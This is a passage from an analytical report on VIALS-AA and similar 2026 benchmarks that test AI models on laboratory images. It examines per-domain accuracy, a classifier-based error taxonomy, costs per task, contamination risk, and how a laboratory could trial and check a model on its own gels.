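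In long runs, Stirrup replaces earlier turns with a summary when the record gets too long for the model. For example, the full trace will still include a crop from turn 10, but by turn 60 the model may have only its own note about that crop. A reviewer could then see a detail in the trace that the model no longer had when it answered.

Editing the image would test an explanation more directly than reading more of the record. For example, someone could move the printed "22" and its arrow below the spot without moving the spot or the ladder. The correct answer would still be 40–50 kDa. If Grok 4.7 estimates the weight from the label's position rather than the spot's, its measurements should shift down with the label, and it would probably give the correct answer for the wrong reason. Moving the spot across the 50 kDa line while keeping the label in place would reveal this, because the model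 would give the same answer even though it was no longer correct.

The same edits would show whether GPT-6 Astra's single enlargement was enough to find the spot. Each version would need several runs. The published examples cannot show how common any of these behaviours is, because they cover 5 of the 161 tasks and Artificial Analysis used them to illustrate how differently models can work.

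## Which images and which steps cause the errors

The best evidence on which mistakes are common comes from Lau and colleagues, who in August 2026 broke down their direct-answering results by type of image and sorted the ten models' failures into seven kinds of error. Among the seven named domains, the models did best on evolutionary trees and worst on cell counting. Most failures seemed to come from misreading the image, not from later calculation or reasoning. The finding about misreading is less certain because a language model sorted the errors without seeing the images.

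### Accuracy by type of image

These are mean accuracies from August, without tools.

| Domain | Best score | Best model | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetics | 43.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Plasmid maps | 38.1% | Muse Spark 1.2 | 21% |
| Flow cytometry | 33.3% | Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 | 22% |
| Protein structure | 33.3% | Muse Spark 1.2 | 16% |
| Molecular structure | 31.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% |
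| Blotting | 30.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 21% |
| Cell counting and quantification | 21.7% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13% |
| Other | 14.3% | Seven models tied | 11% |

All ten models scored higher on trees than on cell counting, but they all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. If the 23 tree questions happen to be unusually easy, every model's tree score will be higher. Strict grading of near misses may also explain some of the low scores on cell counting.

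A single model's accuracy can vary widely between domains. Muse Spark 1.2 led on plasmid maps and protein structure but got only 2 of its 69 attempts at cell counting right. Some of those failures may have been refusals or technical faults, because 13 of its responses were missing and Lau and colleagues do not say from which domains.

In the "Other" category, seven models scored exactly 14.3%, or 3 of 21 attempts. Most likely, all seven solved the same easy task on all three attempts and never solved the other six tasks.

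### How little a domain lead proves

Gemini 4 Carbon leads in three of eight domains on VIALS-AA, according to Artificial Analysis. This is weak evidence that it has particular strengths in those domains. If the five leading models were equally good and equally likely to lead in each domain, at least one of them would lead in three or more about 84% of the time by chance.

A model can also lead a domain by a single task, which is worth 4.3 points in the largest domains (23 tasks each) and 14.3 in "Other". In a paired comparison of two models, a lead must be at least six tasks to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and six is enough only if the trailing model solved no task that the leader missed. Six tasks are worth 26 points in the largest domains and 86 in "Other". Gaps that large would be surprising between models whose overall scores are within five points of each other.

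Artificial Analysis attaches a similar caution to its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, where the result for each practice area rests on five tasks.

The August leads are no more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Muse Spark 1.2 on trees by 8.7 points, or six attempts out of 69, which is equivalent to two tasks. Comparing the August and November leaders in a domain would not measure progress on that kind of image, because the tools and scoring differ.

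### Seven kinds of error

For each model, Lau and colleagues labeled every task it got wrong at least once with a single main cause. Their percentages correspond to 133 to 156 tasks per model, or about 1,430 labels in all.

| Error | What the model did | Range across models | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quantification error | Miscounted objects such as cells, colonies or bands | 28–42% | 34% |
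| Incorrect value or feature selection | Read the wrong value, label, lane, gate or feature | 13–26% | 18% |
| Overlooked evidence | Missed relevant information that is visible in the image | 12–21% | 17% |
| Representation misinterpretation | Misread the structure or conventions of a plot, tree or map | 14–22% | 17% |
| Quantitative reasoning error | Found the right values but got the arithmetic, bounds or units wrong | 4–11% | 8% |
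| Misapplied scientific principle | Used the wrong scientific rule or technique | 2–6% | 4% |
| Fabricated finding | Reported something the image does not support | 0–4% | 1% |

The first four categories together make up 83–93% of each model's errors, and fabricated findings make up at most 4.3%. Lau and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often identifying and interpreting what the image shows, rather than doing the calculation or applying the science afterwards.

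They publish an example of each kind of error. Asked to count the green-outlined cells wholly inside the picture, GPT-5.6 Sol counted five of the six, a visual quantification error. Four models selected the wrong value on the Nrf2 blot when they called lanes 1 and 3 equal. Another question asks which panels in a set of tissue slides show clearly defined blood vessels. The answer is B and I, but five of nine models overlooked the evidence in B and answered only I. The example of representation misinterpretation is a plasmid map on which every model chose a cutting site whose tick mark falls inside a feature called 5′-ssu, so the resulting fragment would lose part of what it was meant to contain.

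Claude Opus 5 made a quantitative reasoning error when it gave the mass of a DNA molecule as 2,571.6 daltons instead of 2,585.7. Mistral Medium 3.5 misapplied a principle by counting a residue as an electrostatic contact, although the diagram marks it with the arc used for hydrophobic contacts. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly listed the three hydrogen bonds that a protein has only in its bound form, but also fabricated three others.

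Models also miscount in images other than pictures of cells. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 59 visual quantification errors, but the cell-counting domain has only 23 tasks, so at least 36 of the errors came from other kinds of image. This error category also covers atoms in a molecule, bands on a gel and contacts around a ligand.

### Sorting errors without the images

Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels, and GPT-4o replaced it in the rare cases where Claude refused or failed. The classifier received the question, the reference answer, and the failed attempt's answer and written reasoning, but not the image. If a model counts five cells and the reference answer is six, that text may not show whether the model missed a faint cell, merged two that touch, or wrongly excluded one near the edge.

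The classifier also received only the first failed attempt at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 355 wrong answers on 141 tasks, so about 60% of them have no label. A task the model failed once counts as much as one it failed three times.

The classifier's instructions are a bigger problem, because they included no category for a model that had the relevant knowledge but failed to see, for example, a cell. Lau and colleagues told the classifier to look for scientific errors rather than "generic labels such as raw perception", and they defined each of the four reading categories as a gap in knowledge. Under those definitions, a model miscounts because it doesn't know which objects the assay's rules include. It reads the wrong value because it doesn't know which measurement matters, and it misreads a diagram because it doesn't know what the diagram encodes. It overlooks evidence because it doesn't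 know what a competent biologist would notice.

The paper's example of miscounting does not fit its definition of the term. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly applied the counting rule by leaving out the two objects that touch the edge, but it found only five of the remaining six.

The paper presents four categories as reading errors, but the classifier's instructions describe the same four as missing knowledge. The 83–93% figure could therefore equally support the claim that models fail mainly because they lack laboratory expertise.

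The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Claude Opus 5 left a methyl group out of the DNA molecule's formula but did the arithmetic correctly, so its error looks more like overlooked evidence. Mistral Medium 3.5's mistake with the hydrophobic arc looks like a misread symbol. Moving both errors to the reading categories would strengthen the paper's conclusion, so the count of reading errors may be too low or too high.

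Some failures fit more than one category. One question is which features on a plasmid map are at least 600 base pairs long. GLM-4.6V chose the "gypsy insulators" because such features are typically that long, instead of measuring them on the map. It both ignored visible evidence and made a claim that the map does not support.

Even the stated cause of an error can be doubtful. Lau and colleagues say GPT-5.6 Sol placed *Salmonella* and *Yersinia* in Enterobacteriaceae because it relied on how close they were on the page rather than the branches. But older classifications put both genera in that family, so the model may have recalled the name from its training instead.

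Human experts checked the judge's marks, but the paper reports no such check of the classifier. The classifier has to find the cause of an error, which is much harder than the judge's task of comparing two short answers.

### Which conclusions survive

The low share of calculation errors is the most reliable result, because a classifier can check written arithmetic without the image. The finding that the models often gave wrong counts is also fairly reliable, because the question and the two answers are usually enough to identify a wrong count.

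The split between failing to see and failing to know is unreliable, as are the exact shares of the four reading categories. The low rate of fabrication is also doubtful. The classifier can spot three extra hydrogen bonds by comparing the answer with the reference, but if a model describes a band that is not on the gel, the classifier cannot detect that the band is missing and may label the error as a wrong value.

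The gains from tools are also evidence that a lack of knowledge was not the only obstacle. This evidence supports part of the paper's conclusion and does not rely on the labels.

Even perfect labels would miss some mistakes in later steps, because when a model misreads an image, we can't tell whether it would have handled the right values correctly. Suppose a model misreads 70% of images and would get the calculation wrong on 20% of tasks even with a correct reading. Calculation would be the main cause of only 8% of its errors, which is within the range that Lau and colleagues report. But the model would still fail 20% of tasks if it read every image correctly.

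A better test would describe the contents of the image to the model in words. For the question about M2-like cells, the tester could supply the percentages for every gate and control, including the irrelevant ones. If the model then reached the right answer, 989, it would have known which values to use and how to use them, so its original error would have come from reading the plot. If it picked the wrong gate from the list, it would lack the knowledge needed to choose the right one. Experts could also examine the images for a few hundred errors and label each error with one or more causes.

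### Errors in runs with tools

The August shares are for models answering without tools, and tools probably change the mix of errors. Claude Opus 5 gave about 365 wrong answers without tools and 165 with tools in OpenCode. Enlarging and measuring should help most with counts and small labels, and least with the meaning of a symbol. If tools had removed all of the model's miscounts and wrong values, which made up 54% of its labelled errors, and nothing else, representation misinterpretation would have risen from 14% of the labelled errors to 30% of those remaining, with no increase in the number of such errors.

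Lau and colleagues report little about these runs, but what they do report supports the same conclusion. They say the remaining failures mostly involved scientific representations and conventions, and the application of other domain knowledge. They do not say what share of the failures involved each, or how they reached this view, so their account is much weaker evidence than the direct-answering analysis, despite that analysis's faults.

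Tests of agents on general images suggest that perception remains a problem even with tools. In *AgentVista*, where the best model was right on 27.3% of tasks, many failures began when an agent misidentified something in a picture, and wrong searches and unreliable tool use followed. Scale AI found that failures on its VisualToolBench came mainly from flawed perception and inefficient tool use rather than the models' core reasoning. These results may differ from the August account because everyday photographs have fewer conventions to misread than a flow cytometry plot or a binding diagram.

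Agents can also fail in ways that the seven categories do not cover. For example, an agent may know which cells to count but write code that merges cells that touch. *Same Biology, Different Scores* argues that current biology benchmarks for agents cannot distinguish missing knowledge from an inability to execute code. It introduces DISSECT, nine biosecurity tasks with matched versions that test the same scientific content with and without code. The distinction matters to developers because better training would help with missing knowledge, while better tools would help with executing code.

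Even a full trace may not show which category an error belongs to. Grok 4.7's error on spot 22 could count as selecting the wrong feature, misreading a convention or overlooking evidence.

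## Deciding whether to use a model on laboratory images

The price per image is the easiest figure for a laboratory to compare, but it is often the least important, because a scientist's time usually costs more and an unnoticed wrong reading can too. VIALS-AA can help a laboratory shortlist models. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 59% at about six cents an image, while the best model scores 64%. But no benchmark can identify which of a model's answers on new images are wrong, so a laboratory also needs to test the model on its own images and have a way to catch mistakes.

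### What one task costs

To calculate the cost per task, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens each model used by their prices. Input, reasoning and answer tokens have separate prices, as do tokens written to or read from a cache. The company averages token use over the three repeats and divides by the number of tasks. The result is the cost of one attempt at a task, so a laboratory that wants three answers to compare pays three times as much.

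The cache affects cost because agents resend the same text at every turn, and providers charge less for text they have already stored. Suppose a run sends 100,000 input tokens, at $2 per million for new text and $0.20 per million for cached text. The input costs 3.8 cents if 90% of it comes from the cache and 20 cents if none does. The VIALS-AA costs assume a representative cache rate for each model, so a laboratory whose software draws less from the cache will pay more.

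The figure covers only calls to the model under test. It excludes the judge, which a laboratory would not need because it has no reference answers for new images. It also excludes the computer that runs the sandbox, the work of setting it up, and the time spent checking the answers.

On launch day, GPT-6 Luna was the cheapest model at $0.02 per task, and Grok 4.7 was the most expensive at $1.77. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost roughly $1.70, about thirty times as much.

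### The score–cost frontier

A model is on the *score–cost frontier*, or Pareto frontier, if no other tested model scores at least as high for the same price or less. Five models were on it at launch: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Along the frontier, a higher score always costs more, so Gemini 4 Carbon must cost more than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Astra more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus 5.5 scored 61% but was not on the frontier, so some other model scored at least as high for the same price or less.

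The frontier is better for ruling models out than for choosing one. The cheapest model in any set is on the frontier even if it gets nearly everything wrong. The scores are also uncertain by several points, so a model just off the frontier may do as well on a laboratory's images as one on it.

The cost per reliably solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the VIALS-AA score. This is about 10 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol ($0.06 ÷ 0.59) and about $2.80 for Opus 5.5. A laboratory that pays for all three runs would spend about 31 cents per reliably solved task with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $8.40 with Opus 5.5.

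Switching from the cheaper model to the more expensive one is worse value than these averages suggest. Running the 161 tasks once costs about $10 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $270 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 reliably solved three or four more tasks, so each extra task solved cost about $65–90, and a lead that small may be due to chance.

### How costs have changed since August

Lau and colleagues also published the cost of their tool-assisted runs. Dividing it by mean accuracy gives the cost per correct answer:

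| Model and harness | Cost per attempt | Mean accuracy | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | $1.05 | 64.2% | $1.63 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | $0.92 | 65.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | $0.72 | 35.2% | $2.03 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | $0.68 | 64.2% | $1.05 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | $0.37 | 60.7% | $0.62 |
| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | $0.34 | 45.8% | $0.74 |
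| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | $0.27 | 49.1% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | $0.16 | 40.4% | $0.38 |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | $0.01 | 7.0% | $0.16 |

In November, GPT-6.1 Sol cost at most about 10 cents per correct answer, because its mean accuracy is at least its 59% score. That is roughly a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differ and the August costs come from the agent software's own records rather than from typical cache rates. However, Opus 5.5 at max effort costs more per attempt than Opus 5 did on its default setting.

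Models were usually much cheaper to run without tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash cost under a cent per attempt without them, or less than 3 cents per correct answer. Kimi K3 was the exception among the better models, because it reasoned at such length without tools that each correct answer cost $1.14, compared with $1.05 with tools.

GLM-4.6V has the lowest cost per correct answer in the table, although 93% of its answers were wrong. The measure is a poor guide for laboratories because it omits the cost of finding and discarding wrong answers.

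### Finding the wrong answers

One approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence. Lau and colleagues did this in August with direct answering, on a scale from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 5 ("clear interpretation"). Seven of the nine models they plotted gave enough low ratings for a comparison. For those seven, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but even the confident answers were right at most 30% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, so their ratings are almost useless as a filter.

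Ratings may work better for current models with tools, which the August test did not cover. A laboratory can collect ratings in a trial, but it should not rely on a high rating until it has checked how often answers with high ratings are right on its own images.

Another approach is to run the model three times and accept only unanimous answers. This flags every task that the model gets right in some runs and wrong in others. It misses tasks on which the model makes the same mistake all three times. Pass^3 does not show how common those are, because it counts a task as failed whether the three wrong answers are identical or different.

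GPT-6 Astra got 63% of tasks right every time and about 25% wrong every time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the shares were 45% and about 25%. The value of unanimity depends on how often the three wrong answers match:

| Never-solved tasks with three matching wrong answers | GPT-6 Astra: unanimous answers that are right | Kimi K3.1 Pro: unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
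| Half | 83% | 78% |
| All | 72% | 64% |

In the worst case, relying on agreement between answers is hardly better than trusting a single one, which is right about 67–71% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 55–65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis has the answers needed to count how often they are unanimous but wrong. Publishing that rate would help laboratories more than publishing a more precise score.

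Asking several models does not remove the problem, because they can make errors on the same image. In August, every model chose an unsuitable cutting site on the same plasmid map, and five of nine overlooked the same panel of blood vessels.

A laboratory can also check for errors without relying on whether the model gives consistent answers. It can mix in images whose answers it already knows, say one in every 20, to keep a running estimate of the error rate, though this does not identify individual mistakes. It can also require a copy of each image with the measured feature circled, so that a reviewer could spot a mistake like Grok 4.7's in seconds.

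A separate measurement is better still where one exists. Densitometry software can compare two bands on a blot. A plasmid's sequence file gives the exact fragment lengths, so a laboratory that has the file doesn't need a model to read the map.

### A trial on the laboratory's own images

A protein laboratory could test a model on its 100 most recent gels, including the ambiguous ones, which VIALS mostly leaves out. Two scientists would read each gel separately before seeing any model's answer, and set an acceptable range for each measurement. At five minutes per reading, this would take about 17 hours of their combined time. Gels on which the scientists cannot agree would go in a separate group, where a model should report the ambiguity.

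The laboratory then runs each candidate model three times in the software it intends to use. At VIALS-AA prices, that would cost about $18 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $510 for Opus 5.5. The laboratory should decide beforehand what counts as agreement between runs, since 48 and 49 kDa may be the same answer for its purposes.

Suppose all 100 gels have settled answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs agree on 75 of them but are wrong on six of those. The error rate among unanimous answers is 8%, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 17%. Even if all 75 had been right, the true rate could be as high as 4%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 unanimous answers with no mistakes.

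Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how much a mistake costs. At $72 an hour, a five-minute reading by a scientist costs $6. Three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.18, and having a scientist read the quarter of gels on which the runs disagree adds an average of $1.50 per gel. For every 100 gels, the laboratory saves $432 but accepts six wrong readings. If scientists would have made no mistakes, this loses money when an undetected error costs more than $72 on average. A miscount in a rough first screen may cost less, but a wrong band that leads someone to repeat a week's experiment costs far more.

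The model's price can also matter. Three runs of Opus 5.5 would cost about $5.10. If those runs disagreed as often, the total would be $6.60, which is more than the scientist's reading would cost.

A model too unreliable to replace the scientist may still be useful as a second reader. The scientist and GPT-6.1 Sol both read every gel, and the scientist looks again wherever they differ. One run of the model costs six cents. The same trial can measure this benefit, because the two scientists' separate readings show how often one of them makes a mistake and whether the model's reading would have revealed it.

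### Other tests from 2026

The benchmark closest to VIALS-AA is BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI built around 100 routine laboratory tasks. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The AI agent has to interpret gels, colony plates, microscope images and instrument readings, notice errors, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points on its "xhigh" setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

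GPT-6 Astra's mistakes resemble those on VIALS. One task involved colony PCR, which copies a stretch of DNA from bacterial colonies to find out which ones carry the intended gene. The model distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, so it picked the wrong colony. When counting colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. These two errors partly cancel, so a total can be nearly right even when many of the individual identifications are wrong. A copy of the plate with the counted colonies marked would reveal these errors.

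OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) covers a much wider range of work, from designing experiments to writing up results. Its 750 tasks come from 173 scientists. Each task has 25 grading criteria on average, and a model passes by earning at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, passed 36.1% of tasks overall, with 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. The older GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% of the text-only tasks and 21.9% of those with files or links.

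This is weaker evidence about images than it appears, because the attachments include PDFs, tables and DNA sequences as well as figures, and the tasks that need them may be harder for other reasons. A fairer test would give the model the same task twice, once with the file and once with an expert's written description of it. GPT-Rosalind also passed only 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers, though OpenAI notes that strict grading may partly explain this. The results date from June and don't show how well current models perform.

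Google DeepMind's MKA tests office and technical work with complicated visual files, such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), it has 200 private tasks across ten industries. Agents produce slides, spreadsheets, reports or marked-up images, and a judge model grades each task against about 70 weighted criteria. The headline score counts only the harder criteria, which the designers chose to distinguish between strong models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Opus 5.5 with 53%.

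MKA runs in Stirrup, like VIALS-AA, but it allows web search and up to 250 turns, so a good score may reflect skill at research and document-writing as much as skill at reading images. Fable 5.2's overall lead is also of limited use to a laboratory, because Gemini 4 Argon leads on the science tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the healthcare tasks.

None of these tests covers the decision that usually follows reading an image, which is what experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records a laboratory had at 20 real decision points and asked for the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus 5.5 took 35. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they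 needed.

| Test | Tasks | Scoring | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIALS-AA | 161 | Short answer right in all three attempts | Gemini 4 Carbon, 64% |
| BioBasicsBench | 100 | Average share of points | GPT-6 Astra, 66.7% |
| LifeSciBench | 750 | Share of tasks with at least 70% of points | GPT-Rosalind, 36.1% |
| MKA | 200 | Weighted share of harder criteria | Claude Fable 5.2, 57% |
| LabBench | 20 | Average share of criteria | GPT-6 Astra, 40.8% |

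The percentages in the last column cannot be compared with one another. VIALS-AA gives no credit for a partly correct answer and BioBasicsBench does, so GPT-6 Astra's similar scores on the two tests (63% and 66.7%) do not confirm each other.

The two tests give more similar results on cost. On MKA, Fable 5.2 costs $31.97 per task, Gemini 4 Carbon $6.29 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.11, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores within ten points of the top. The last few points are by far the most expensive on both MKA and VIALS-AA, so GPT-6.1 Sol is a sensible first candidate for a trial. Because the best model differs between the tests, it also makes sense to include a second candidate from another developer.

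### Exposure to training data

The 161 VIALS questions have been public since August, so a model trained after that may have seen them. This could happen even if its developer didn't intend to cheat, because copies of public questions spread across the web. The sandbox has no internet access, so an agent can't look up answers during a run, but it could still reproduce answers from its training data.

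A simple check is to ask the questions without the images. A model could guess some answers, such as the name of a common bacterial group. But if it reported 989 cells per 100,000 for the flow cytometry question without the plots, it would almost certainly have been exposed to the answer before. A trace that shows an agent answering correctly without opening the image is a similar clue.

Handshake AI's main safeguard is the set of private questions it is writing. If there were 300 of them and a model scored around 64%, its score would have to drop by more than about nine points from the public set to be distinguishable from chance. A drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. Running a model from before August, such as Claude Opus 5, on both sets would help show whether they are, because that model cannot have trained on the published questions.

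FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, an earlier biology benchmark, released 80% of its questions and kept 20% private to detect models that had trained on the rest. Splitting VIALS the same way would leave only 32 private questions, and a score on them would have a margin of error of about 17 points. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on microscope images, is more exposed to models having trained on its data, since all 16 of its tasks use public datasets.

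Training on questions like those in VIALS is harder to detect and not necessarily a fault. A developer might buy thousands of new gel questions from Handshake AI or a competitor, and its model might then read gels better. But the model could also learn the style of VIALS questions, which have single short answers, and improve less on the ambiguous images that a laboratory also has to read. A laboratory can best guard against this by testing models on its own unpublished images, which it already has in large numbers.

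### Commercial interests

Handshake AI sells expert data, so it benefits from hard questions and low scores, but this gives it no reason to favour any particular developer. A more specific concern is that the company may hold private VIALS questions while selling similar material for training. Lau and colleagues describe no barrier between the two businesses. A public commitment never to sell the private questions would be a simple safeguard.

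Artificial Analysis works with companies it ranks. Four days after publishing VIALS-AA, which ranked a Google model first, it announced the MKA partnership with Google DeepMind. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an alliance with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI to measure AI cyber defence, and partners contributed some of the benchmarks. These ties could influence which tests the company runs and promotes, but they are not evidence of biased scores. On MKA, it reported an Anthropic model ahead of Google's.

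As safeguards, Artificial Analysis says it bans payment for results, tests every model under identical conditions, and publishes its prompts, grading criteria and limitations. It also says it tries not to penalise models unfairly for answers that follow its instructions.

OpenAI has a more direct interest in BioBasicsBench and LifeSciBench, because it wrote both tests and sells the models it reports on. It does publish unflattering results, including the colony miscount and the fall in LifeSciBench scores when files are attached. *BIABench* formally declares as a competing interest that its authors helped develop Agentic-J, an AI agent for analysing microscope images.

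Outsiders can check VIALS-AA more easily than most of these tests. At launch prices, repeating all 483 attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $29, plus the cost of the judge and the sandbox. Outsiders can do this only because the questions are public, which also means models could be trained on them. MKA's tasks are private, so they are harder to train on, but a laboratory that doubts the scores cannot rerun the test.
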